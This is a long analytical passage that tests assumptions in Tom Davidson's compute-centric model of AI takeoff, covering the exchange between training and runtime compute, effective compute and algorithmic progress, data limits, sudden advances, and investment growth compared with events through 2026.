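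Ord also points to the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. If this generation time stays fixed, technology can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. In Davidson's median results, software efficiency doubles in 0.2 years (about ten weeks) when full automation is a year away, while his example of an AGI training run takes four months. Some improvements make existing systems more efficient without a new training run, but improvements that need one would arrive more slowly than the smooth equation assumes. Ord's argument is therefore a reason to expect a somewhat slower final stretch, even if r and λ are right.

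## Testing the exchange between training compute and runtime compute

Developers can sometimes get better results from an AI system without a new training run by using more runtime compute. They can let it reason longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If runtime compute can make up for a smaller training run, AI could automate every cognitive task before anyone trains a system at the full AGI training requirement, which Davidson puts at 1e36 FLOP.

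### How extra thinking replaces training

In Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems, in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best one improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Training the larger model takes 30 times the compute if the amount of data stays the same, or 900 times if the data grow in proportion to the model. A hundredfold increase in runtime compute therefore replaced between 1.5 and three orders of magnitude of training compute. However, generating 100 solutions with the small model uses about three times as much compute as generating one with the larger model.

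The Full Takeoff Model describes this exchange with a rate and a cap. The rate sets how much extra runtime compute makes up for a given shortfall in training, and the cap limits the shortfall. Davidson's examples fit a simple formula, in which *s* is the factor by which a training run falls short of the requirement:

runtime compute per copy = normal amount × s^k, for *s* up to the cap

In one example, a training run ten times too small needs 100 times the thinking time, so *k* is 2. In another, a run 100 times too small needs the same 100-fold increase, so *k* is 1. Davidson thinks the exchange could reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

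### How many copies one training run could operate

He expects this much because runtime compute is extremely plentiful in his best-guess scenario by the time anyone can train AGI. *Takeoff speeds report* starts from an estimate of 1e17 operations per second to run one AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson then allows a factor of three because AI doesn't need sleep or leisure and a factor of two for better motivation. Matching one human worker in the wider economy therefore takes a sixth of the original figure, or about 1.7e16 operations per second. A working year of 250 eight-hour days has 7.2 million seconds, so:

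1.7e16 × 7.2 million ≈ 1.2e23 FLOP per working year

1e36 ÷ 1.2e23 ≈ 8 trillion working years

Training AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one copy for a working year. The training compute could run 10 trillion copies around the clock for a little over two months. Davidson's summary rounds the compute needed to run a copy down to 1e16, which extends this to about four months. If training takes four months, the same chips can run 10 trillion AGIs as soon as it ends, compared with about 3.5 billion human workers in the world.

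Better algorithms don't change this ratio in the model, because they reduce the compute needed for training and for running AI by the same factor. But Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out that real developers can use better algorithms to get more copies, faster copies or more capable ones. If they mostly choose capability, the number of copies will grow more slowly than it does in the model.

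Davidson also considers developers who use the surplus to make up for a smaller training run. In his example, they train a system with 1e34 FLOP. Their chips could run 100 billion AGIs, but each copy of this weaker system needs 100 times as much compute to do an AGI's work, so the chips can do the work of only one billion AGIs. The table extends his example to other runs, assuming four months of training and 1e16 operations per second per AGI.

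| Training run | Shortfall | Equivalent number of AGIs, k = 1 | Equivalent number of AGIs, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | none | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1e35 | 10 times | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 1e34 | 100 times | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 1e33 | 1,000 times | 10 million | 10,000 |

All the world's AI chips could run about ten times these numbers, since Davidson expects the largest training run to use roughly a tenth of the chips a few years after wake-up. A training run could then be about two orders of magnitude too small at *k* = 1, or 1.5 orders at *k* = 2, and still produce AI that could replace every worker. Software research needs far fewer workers, and Davidson puts the current number in the tens of thousands. To replace only them, the run could be up to three orders of magnitude too small even at *k* = 2.

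The surplus is much smaller if AGI is easy to train. With a requirement of 1e31, the chips from the training run could operate only 100 million AGIs, and all the world's chips about a billion. That isn't enough to replace everyone, so no chips would be left over for extra thinking. At 1e28, the training chips could operate only 100,000 AGIs, and Davidson doubts that below that level AGI would speed up research much. In his January 2023 post, he estimated that the exchange could easily bring AGI forward by about five years at 1e36, by more with a higher requirement and by less with a lower one.

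### Whether the published estimate includes the exchange

The draft that Davidson sent to an external reviewer had the exchange turned off. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer rated this a high-severity problem because the results were very sensitive to the exchange and there was such a strong case that developers would make it. Davidson had written that experiments supported exchanging at least a few orders of magnitude, but no more without additional tricks, while theory seemed to allow the exchange almost indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict between experiment and theory, having worked out a theoretical model in which the exchange stops at about three orders of magnitude.

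The published report's best-guess run, which reaches full automation in 2044, does not include the exchange. Davidson applies the five-year gain from the exchange to that date separately. The Monte Carlo analysis probably does include it, because its median date is ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors date, and Davidson attributes this partly to his framework letting developers use enormous amounts of runtime compute to reach full automation sooner.

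The effect on the length of takeoff is harder to establish. The exchange shortens takeoff if it lowers the training needed for 100% of tasks by more than it lowers the training needed for 20%. It appears to do so, given how many copies developers could run. In the best-guess scenario, AI reaches the 20% mark with a run of 1e32, when all the world's chips could operate about 10 billion AGIs. Replacing a fifth of the world's workers takes 700 million, so at *k* = 1 developers could manage with a run only about four times smaller than otherwise required. At the 100% mark, they could manage with one about 170 times smaller. The gap between the two marks then shrinks by about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or by 1.1 at *k* = 2. Since each order of magnitude adds roughly a year to a year and a half, takeoff would be between one and 2.5 years shorter.

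That estimate is probably too high. AI at the 20% mark may need less compute to run than AGI, which would leave more room for the exchange early on. A cap of one order of magnitude on the exchange would also limit the narrowing to about half an order of magnitude.

A comparison of published figures also suggests that the exchange shortens takeoff. The 3.5-year takeoff that critics have quoted probably comes from a best-guess run with the exchange turned on. If nothing else differs between that run and the five-year run in the report, the exchange shortens takeoff by about a year and a half. But takeoff falls from five years to three in the Monte Carlo analysis, and Davidson explains the whole drop without mentioning the exchange. The exchange's effect on takeoff length could therefore be anything from negligible to about two years. Its effect on the date of AGI is larger and better documented.

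### The price of longer thinking

The critic who rewrote the difficulty curve doubted that businesses would pay for so much runtime compute. If AI is costly to fit into existing work, businesses may want only models that are cheap to run, even if more runtime compute would make a model more capable. The exchange might therefore be possible in principle but not apply to the systems that automate the economy.

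This objection was part of a wider argument against Davidson's claim that, for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. The critic supposed that someone who learns of large barriers to automation might widen the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, change the substitution parameter from −0.5 to −1.25 and remove the exchange. With these changes, the simulation produces a slower takeoff and later AGI. Removing the exchange probably accounts for much of the delay, because a wider gap alone makes AGI arrive sooner. Users therefore shouldn't assume they can change the gap and leave the exchange as it was.

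Prices give some idea of how strong the objection is. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the cost of renting an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1e14 operations per second, at $1 an hour. An AGI that needs 1e16 operations per second would therefore cost $100 an hour to run. But a training run of 1e36 FLOP would cost almost $3 quintillion at the same price. The model limits spending on a training run to about 1% of world output, or $1 trillion, so effective compute has to become almost three million times cheaper before anyone can afford that run.

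A developer who relies on the exchange can start earlier, when compute is still more expensive. The table gives the hourly cost of doing one AGI's work when the price of the smaller training run first falls to $1 trillion.

| Training run | Hourly cost, k = 1 | Hourly cost, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e35 | less than 1 cent | 4 cents |
| 1e34 | 36 cents | $36 |
| 1e33 | $36 | $36,000 |

A cost of 36 cents an hour would deter few businesses. Cost becomes a serious limit between two and three orders of magnitude, depending on the rate, so the critic's objection mainly casts doubt on the top of Davidson's range. The objection is much stronger if AGI is easy to train. With Kokotajlo's requirement of 3e29, a developer could afford the full training run at the A100 price, when an AGI still cost $100 an hour, and a hundred times as much thinking would cost $10,000 an hour.

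### The supply of chips for running AI

In the comments on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, one reader asked whether Davidson had considered the chips needed to run AGI once it exists. The reader imagined a system that runs on 250 machines with 16 chips each, costs $100 million, and does the work of ten exceptionally able people. At $10 million per person, the system would change little until manufacturers had greatly expanded production, which would give the world a period of warning.

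Another commenter replied that the model does include the cost of running AI, but that the cost of training exceeds it by the 13 orders of magnitude calculated above. The two commenters assumed fairly similar hardware. If each of those 4,000 chips is as fast as an A100, the system uses about 4e16 operations per second for each person it replaces, only two or three times the model's figure. They disagree about how cheap computation will be when AGI arrives. If training AGI takes 1e36 operations, computation must first become millions of times cheaper, and the period of warning mostly disappears. If it takes 3e29, the first commenter's scenario is quite plausible.

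Davidson answers that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck in the simulation, even though the model limits AI for software research to about 20% of the world's compute. He accepts in the full report that runtime compute can be scarce if AGI is easy to train. He also notes that demand could push chip prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, an effect he hadn't analysed.

The exchange weakens this answer. Runtime compute is plentiful in the best-guess scenario because training an AGI takes so much more compute than running one, and a developer who stops training at 1e34 gives up most of that surplus. In the earlier example, output falls from the equivalent of 10 trillion AGIs to the equivalent of one billion. A shortage of chips, or competing demand for them, would then directly affect the date of full automation.

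### Where longer thinking stops helping

Repeated attempts work best when the system sometimes succeeds and a good answer is easy to recognise. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a perfect checker examines the results. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, 100 attempts give only a 0.01% chance of success. On a hard task, a smaller training run can easily reduce the success rate that much, so the runtime compute needed to compensate may suddenly become very large.

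Imperfect checking also limits the exchange. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. When 1% of attempts are correct, about half of the accepted answers are right. When 0.1% are correct, only 9% are, and more attempts don't improve that share. Runtime compute should therefore replace more training compute in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, than in work such as business strategy, where the outcome may take years to become clear. AI research includes both work that is easy to check, such as writing code that can be tested, and work that is harder to check, such as choosing a research direction.

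These limits may make a single cap misleading. Full automation covers every cognitive task, so the tasks on which extra thinking helps least determine how much smaller the final training run can be. A result from maths problems, like OpenAI's, is likely to overstate that reduction, but it could still be a fair guide to how early AI can take over some of the tasks in AI research. If longer thinking helps most with the easier tasks, it brings the 20% mark forward by more than the 100% mark. That would make takeoff longer, whereas one would infer a shorter takeoff from the numbers of copies.

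Davidson's evidence and the reviewer's analysis both predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through many intermediate steps before answering. These models have made longer thinking a normal way to use AI, but they also make the exchange harder to measure, because part of the gain that appears at runtime comes from the training that taught them to use the extra time. A clean test would keep one trained system fixed, vary how long it thinks, and compare it on the same jobs with systems trained on more compute. The reviewer's 2023 estimate of three orders of magnitude can't replace that test.

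### Dividing compute between training and running

If the exchange works over a wide range, it also affects how developers should divide their compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains why they should use similar amounts for training and for inference (running the trained model). Suppose a developer uses one unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute lets the model do equally good work with a tenth of the inference compute, the developer can use ten units for each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20.

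More generally, suppose that β orders of magnitude of training can replace α orders of magnitude of inference. The cheapest division is then:

share for training = α/(α + β)

share for inference = β/(α + β)

If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces *k* orders of magnitude of inference compute, training and inference each get half of the compute at *k* = 1, and training gets two thirds at *k* = 2. One use would exceed the other by an order of magnitude only if *k* were below 0.1 or above 10.

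The same reasoning applies to Davidson's best-guess scenario, where replacing 3.5 billion workers for a year takes about 4e32 FLOP of runtime compute and training at 1e36 FLOP takes about 2,400 times as much. Total compute is lowest when the training run is about 50 times smaller at *k* = 1, or about ten times smaller at *k* = 2. A developer who only wanted to save money would therefore choose a run 1 to 1.7 orders of magnitude below the requirement, if the exchange works that far. This supports the reviewer's view that the exchange belongs in the default settings.

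There is little evidence on how companies divide compute between training models and running them (inference). Epoch AI made one estimate from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models then were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training took about three times as much compute per token as inference, so a year of inference used about as much compute as training one model. The estimate is rough and covers only one company. It uses figures from around early 2024 and ignores differences between the models OpenAI was running.

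Epoch AI also warns that developers may exhaust the known methods of trading training compute for inference compute. If they have already cut the compute needed for inference as far as they can and demand keeps growing, inference could take most of the compute, and it would then be a poor approximation to assume equal spending on training and inference.

The comparison also leaves out experiments. In a review of GATE, a later Epoch AI model of AI and the economy, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that companies were using more compute for research than for training or useful inference, though he gave no measurements. If he is right, longer thinking would compete with experiments for the same chips, so an AI company that gave its automated researchers 100 times as much thinking time could get better ideas but have fewer chips left to test them.

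## Testing effective compute as a single measure of progress

Davidson's model treats every improvement in AI methods except longer thinking as a saving of training compute. It calculates effective compute by multiplying physical compute by a single factor for software efficiency. This formula implies that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size. It also implies that an AI's abilities depend only on the product, so a run of 1e30 FLOP with algorithms 100 times as efficient as those of 2020 should produce the same abilities as a run of 1e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson says that AGI in this framework comes from improving and scaling up current approaches, without a new paradigm.

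His requirement of 1e36 FLOP with "2020 algorithms" already allows for some discoveries made after 2020. He imagines that experts in 2020 get the compute and then have two to five years to experiment before they design the training run.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The external reviewer rated the multiplication as a high-severity problem. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, he proposed treating software as an exponent instead:

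effective compute = hardware^software

His main evidence was a 2021 study of audio data by Droppo and Elibol. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory). For both, the loss (a measure of prediction error) fell towards the same floor of 0.307 as training compute grew:

loss = 0.307 + constant × compute^(−a)

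The exponent *a* was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, and the two curves crossed at about 3.5e18 FLOP. Calling that point C₀ and setting the losses equal gives:

(LSTM compute/C₀)^0.167 = (transformer compute/C₀)^0.197

LSTM compute/C₀ = (transformer compute/C₀)^1.18

The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the 0.18 power of compute.

| Transformer training run, in FLOP | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
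|---|---|
| 1e20 | about 2 times as much |
| 1e24 | about 10 times |
| 1e30 | about 115 times |
| 1e36 | about 1,400 times |

Between 1e24 and 1e36 the advantage grows about 150-fold, and a multiplier measured at 1e24 does not include any of that growth. The reviewer thought it reasonable to expect an advance of this size every five to ten years. Three such advances before AGI would raise the error to a factor of several million.

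The factor of 150 overstates the correction to Davidson's requirement, because it applies to a physical run of 1e36 FLOP and a developer with the better algorithm would need a much smaller run. If a future advance had the same exponents and crossing point, a run of about 2e33 FLOP would match a 1e36 FLOP run with the old algorithm. A fixed tenfold multiplier would put the required run at 1e35 FLOP, which is about 50 times too high. A correction of that size is still large enough to bring AGI years closer.

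The effect on takeoff length is smaller. With an exponent of 1.18, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude in the old units takes only 3.4 orders of magnitude of physical compute. If each order takes a year to a year and a half, takeoff would be somewhat less than a year shorter. Davidson had already made part of this correction in *Takeoff speeds report*, where he lowered one of his estimates of the gap partly because new prompting and fine-tuning techniques might make performance rise faster with scale.

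### What experiments on language models found

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It credited the transformer with a roughly sevenfold gain, but warned that this could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They retrained a small transformer many times, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate reductions.

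A further experiment compared transformers and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at reaching the harder target of 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the larger training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352.

A second change also saved more compute in larger training runs. Developers had been following a rule that put too much of their compute into larger models and too little into more data. Correcting the rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at the scale of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the changes they counted reduced it by a factor of 3,360, and these two made up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

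The reviewer was right about the transformer, but the experiments give less support to his expectation of similar advances every five to ten years. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four components that developers had changed since 2017, the exponent hardly changed. Some earlier studies had also found little difference in exponents between architectures.

The 2023 figures are extrapolations from very small networks, and nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The experiments don't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023, which could also have scale-dependent effects.

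If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute also slows software progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year when training compute grows about fourfold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would grow by about 28% a year on the same curve. Davidson's model has no such link, although it assumes that training runs grow more slowly once they reach a cap on their share of the world's chips. Adding this link would lengthen the later part of a long takeoff.

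### The measured pace of software progress

Davidson assumed that software for training AGI was doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, because most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years. Most newer measurements show faster doubling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects four of them. The table lists these as doubling times, converted where necessary.

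| What researchers measured | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run open models at a fixed score on a science test | 7 months | 4 to 19 months |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Compute to train image recognition to a fixed performance | 9 months | 4 to 25 months |
| Only those language-model gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | about 8 years | not reported |

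Tadepalli gave half the weight to the first row and split the rest equally, which gives a doubling time of about nine months. The last row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and shows far slower progress than the others.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. A series of ever-larger transformers shows growing algorithmic gains when compared with the LSTM, even if nobody improves the transformer, but none when compared with an earlier transformer. Davidson measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2020, when transformers were already standard, so gains over the LSTM shouldn't count. Dividing the total gain of 3,360 times by the transformer's 352 leaves a gain of at most about tenfold between 2017 and 2023, or a doubling about every 1.8 years. That is only slightly faster than Davidson's assumption, though it excludes most improvements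 in data.

Davidson estimated that faster software progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also shorten takeoff. His toy calculation gives a rough idea of how much shorter takeoff would be. Without AI automation, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once chip share stops rising, and software contributes about 0.13 of that. If software efficiency doubled every nine months, it would contribute 0.4, for a total of about 0.67. The last three orders of magnitude of the gap would then take four and a half years rather than seven and a half.

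A user of the model can't make this correction by raising only the returns to research. Tadepalli estimated that research staff at leading AI companies had more than doubled every year since late 2022, while Davidson assumed growth of 25% a year after wake-up. Much of the faster progress may therefore come from faster hiring, which companies can't sustain for long. The faster progress doesn't show that AI researchers would get more out of each unit of effort.

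### Wider abilities and cheaper work

The second implication of Davidson's formula, that abilities depend only on the product, also has a rival. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Both depend on the level of technology, *A*, but they can rise at different rates:

share of tasks left to people = A^(−μ)

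work per unit of compute = constant × A^η

With μ = 1 and η = 0.5, for example, doubling *A* halves the share of tasks left to people but raises the work per unit of compute by only 41%. If η were zero, raising *A* would let AI take on more tasks, but the same chips would be spread across all of them and do no more work in total.

Tadepalli criticizes a simpler kind of growth model, in which enough first-year computer science students could outperform one outstanding AI researcher. The objection applies less to Davidson's model, in which AI can't do a task until someone trains a large enough system, and running more copies can substitute for training only to a limited extent. But the model uses the same software factor for training and running AI, so it can't represent a discovery that lets existing systems run on much less compute without helping to train better ones. Such a discovery would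 speed up the research that AI can already do without bringing the remaining tasks any closer to automation.

### Data and training environments

Davidson's model has no separate input for data, or for the environments in which AI systems practise tasks and get feedback. He lists this as a limitation and says it could bias the result either way. Takeoff will be slower than the model predicts if good data and environments take a long time to produce, and faster if developers can produce them quickly. He suggested replacing the effective FLOP gap with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute, better data or both.

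Under the corrected rule for training language models, data should grow with the square root of training compute. If better algorithms supply two of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's gap, physical compute must grow a hundredfold and data tenfold. In a three-year takeoff, data would have to double about every 11 months. Davidson noted that the supply of high-quality data, unlike compute, wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

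Better data can substitute for some of this growth. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that reported a tenfold efficiency gain from one carefully filtered dataset, though most of the older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another. They also cite a September 2026 essay by Patel and Han, who attribute most progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) to data. If that is right, part of what researchers measure as software progress depends on a resource the model leaves out.

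A shortage of data would probably affect some tasks much more than others. As the reviewer pointed out, developers can generate almost unlimited practice material for programming. They can't do the same for work such as business strategy, where results are slow and hard to check. AI might therefore be able to do 20% of tasks on schedule, but a lack of data could delay the rest and lengthen takeoff. The critic who rewrote the difficulty curve described a similar case, in which AI learns the easy tasks quickly, poor data delays the others, and investors then cut their spending, so AGI comes late even if it takes little compute.

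AI research may suffer less from this problem, since so much of it is programming. Faster research could then produce better methods for learning from little data, or AI systems could build practice environments for their successors. Davidson expected automation and rising investment to increase the supply of data as well as compute. His only numerical allowance for data is an unspecified part of the 30% he added to takeoff lengths for practical delays.

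### Sudden advances

The reviewer's larger worry was that a single idea might produce the progress that the takeoff model expects from years of steady growth. He said he wouldn't be shocked if a new method pushed AI "rapidly over the finish line in the next few years". His example was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He compared the change to the difference between quick intuition and deliberate thought in people, and argued that measures of algorithmic efficiency can't capture it. Those measures record how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score, while the new method lets a language model do something it couldn't do before.

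The reasoning models that companies later built on this idea are a partial test of effective compute as a measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, but made models much more expensive to run. Even this change can therefore be expressed roughly as a multiplier after the fact. But an average over many tests can hide very uneven gains, and the compute-centric model could not predict when the jump would come.

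Chain-of-thought prompting also appeared in 2022, within the two to five years of experiments that Davidson allows his imagined experts. They might well have found it, in which case the requirement of 1e36 FLOP should already include its benefit, and subtracting it would count it twice. In practice the requirement is based largely on comparisons with the brain, so it's hard to tell which later discoveries it includes.

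Davidson replied that he found the specific arguments for discontinuities unconvincing, but he put the chance of a substantial one around the human range at about 6%. He defined a substantial discontinuity as a single jump worth more than ten years of progress at previous rates. He also estimated that effective compute in the largest runs had been growing by about one order of magnitude a year, so a jump would have to be worth more than ten orders of magnitude to qualify. That is far more than the entire gap he estimated between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them. The 6% estimate therefore excludes much smaller jumps that would still matter.

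For instance, a jump worth one order of magnitude of effective compute in the middle of takeoff would shorten it from three years to roughly two. The same jump before AI reached 20% of tasks would bring AGI forward but might hardly change the length of takeoff, because both milestones would arrive earlier by about the same amount.

In his overall estimate, Davidson added ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year, which seems to allow for some of these cases. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a chance of about 15% before the addition and about 25% after it. Most of the 25% doesn't depend on a jump, since Davidson also argued in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that steady progress alone could produce a takeoff of less than a year.

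## Comparing the assumed spending and delays with events since 2023

AI progress depends partly on how much companies spend on training runs and how soon researchers use new systems. Davidson sets the growth rates for investment by hand, raises them at wake-up, and assumes that people use AI as soon as it can do a task. His model doesn't simulate how companies decide how much to invest or when to adopt a new system. Enough has happened since 2023 to test some of these assumptions.

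### How Davidson chose the growth rates

Davidson called his investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He expected that after wake-up, buyers would pay for as many AI chips as manufacturers could produce, so growth would depend on how fast production could expand. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he estimated growth of 15% to 30% a year from the revenue growth of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, 20% to 30% from wartime munitions production, and 10% to 25% from the time it takes to build a chip factory. He averaged the midpoints to get 22%, which means doubling about every three years. A figure below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him. The rate refers to the number of chips, so higher prices don't count as growth.

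He thought a single training run could use at most about 10% of the computation the world's chips perform in a year, for example by using 30% of them for four months. The largest run in mid-2022 used about 2e24 FLOP, which left room for an increase of three to four orders of magnitude. He expected developers to cover about two of these orders of magnitude by 2030, as spending on the largest run rose from $10 million to $4 billion.

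In the model, the largest training run's share of the world's chips triples every year after wake-up until it reaches the cap. Open Philanthropy's summary gives the growth rate as 72%, but at that continuous rate the share only doubles each year. Tripling requires a continuous rate of 110%, which also appears in the full report. The toy calculation seems to use the lower rate, since its initial speed is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and would be almost 0.9 at 110%.

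To estimate growth in research spending, Davidson looked at past surges. US defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew at 36% from a small base. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, increased its research spending by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. He assumed annual growth of 17% for hardware, and 25% for software because that field was smaller and already growing faster. He worried that the hardware assumption was too cautious, because spending might double in a single jump before returning to steady growth.

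### Profits, delays and displaced workers

The model does not link investment to profit, which Davidson called a significant weakness when a commenter on his January 2023 post asked about incentives. AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after investors had recognised what AI could do. Takeoff would then be slower. Users of Davidson's model can represent this case only by entering lower growth rates, whereas later models derive investment from expected profit.

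In reply to the objection that firms take time to adopt AI, Davidson said he didn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production, because neither involves selling to customers who might distrust AI, and both face fewer regulations than most industries. He added that his definition of "readily" already allows up to a year for adoption, and that he had represented the difficulty of partial automation with a smaller effective FLOP gap.

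In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the external reviewer accepted that delays and a smaller gap might both shorten the measured takeoff, but argued that they lead to very different growth. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings take just under two years. If researchers need three months to put each doubling to use, no doubling can take less than three months, and ten take three and a half years. Runaway growth therefore requires the delay to shrink towards zero. The reviewer thought this might happen as AI approached AGI, but wanted Davidson either to defend the assumption or to add the delay to the model.

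The reviewer is right about runaway growth, but the effect on the three-year estimate depends on how long the delay is. A three-month delay would matter only towards the end of takeoff, when software efficiency doubles about every ten weeks in the median results, while a one-year delay would slow much of the last two years. The model does include one such delay for hardware, a year between designing a chip and selling it.

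Delays can also make takeoff look shorter, depending on how it is measured. One could measure from when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to the economy to when AI could overpower humanity if it wanted to. Slow adoption pushes back the start, but the end requires no adoption by ordinary firms. Davidson expected this interval to be many years shorter than his model predicts, and thought it might even be negative, with the dangerous system coming first.

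Davidson accepted that takeoff would take longer if displaced workers were slow to move into other work, but not much longer, because most of the acceleration comes from AI research, where he expected AI to take over only parts of jobs. He cited a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but all of them in very few.

Another commenter raised a problem that moving workers around doesn't solve. As AI takes over research, more of the remaining human work is checking output that people don't yet trust. Davidson agreed that a lack of trust could prevent full automation. However, he was forecasting when AI *could* readily automate research, so if trust were the only obstacle, he might still count the milestone as reached, even if a laboratory's staff were still reviewing all of the AI's work.

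### Spending and training runs since 2022

The reviewer asked for some validation of the model and suggested looking for surprising predictions testable by about 2027. He also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade. Davidson had partly fitted the inputs to that period, so events after publication are a better test. Spending is the easiest assumption to check.

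Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in late 2026, twice the figure a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's November 2026 report *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. At that rate, Nvidia earns about $430 billion a year from data centres. Davidson estimated the whole AI chip market at about $20 billion in 2022 and cited forecasts that it would grow 15-fold by 2030, to about $300 billion. Nvidia alone has passed that level four years early. If the market had grown at the 22% a year he assumed for the period after wake-up, it would have reached only about $50 billion by now.

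The compute used to train leading models has also grown quickly, by a factor of four to five a year in Epoch AI's summary of the trend. The table converts Davidson's assumptions into yearly multiples for comparison. His compute figures are based on FLOP per dollar doubling every three years.

| Growth per year | Davidson, before wake-up | Davidson, after wake-up | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 1.4 times | 1.25 times | about 2 times |
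| Compute in the largest training run | 2.7 times | 3.3 to 4.8 times, then 1.6 at the cap | 4 to 5 times |
| Labour in software research | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | more than 2 times |

The first figure is the growth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from Davidson's 2022 baseline. It overstates growth in the number of chips because more than half of Nvidia's revenue was profit, so much of the spending reflects high prices, which Davidson deliberately left out. The last figure is Tadepalli's estimate for leading AI companies, which have probably grown faster than the field as a whole.

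He had also warned against extrapolating from the AI chip market, because it was probably growing by displacing other chips rather than by adding factories. Such displacement can't continue indefinitely. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is already almost four fifths of what the entire semiconductor industry earned when he wrote. If that revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach his ceiling for spending on AI compute, 10% of world output or about $10 trillion, by around 2031. So 22% may still be a reasonable rate for a later period, but it was far too low for the past four years.

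Training compute is measured in operations rather than dollars, so its growth is harder to attribute to prices. Epoch AI also checked whether developers were using more of their chips' capacity. In the 22 models with usable data, the fraction in use rose by about 10% a year, which would explain only about 7% of the growth in compute.

This pace also looks hard to sustain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, a growth factor of about 2.5 a year. Training compute that grows by a factor of four to five a year needs another source of growth, such as longer training runs, and developers can't lengthen those forever.

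### How much room is left

In Davidson's model, developers have to cross four orders of magnitude during takeoff, and one of them comes from using a larger share of the world's chips. The length of takeoff therefore depends directly on how much that share can still grow.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. The leading developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's share covers research, training and serving customers, whereas Davidson's 10% cap applies to a single training run. If OpenAI put a third of its compute into one run for four months, that run would use between 1.1% and 1.7% of the world's total for the year. The share used by a single run could then still grow six- to ninefold before reaching the cap. This is a little less than the one order of magnitude in the toy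 calculation, and developers may use up more of this room for growth before AI reaches 20% of tasks.

Davidson had noticed this effect, writing that scaling up training runs before the 20% mark was a sure way to avoid the fastest takeoffs, since it would leave less room for a sudden increase later. He didn't recommend it, partly because it could also cause an earlier wake-up and bring AGI forward. The spending boom since 2023 has scaled up training runs in roughly this way. If only half an order of magnitude from chip share remained at the start of takeoff, the toy calculation would give almost nine years instead of seven and a half.

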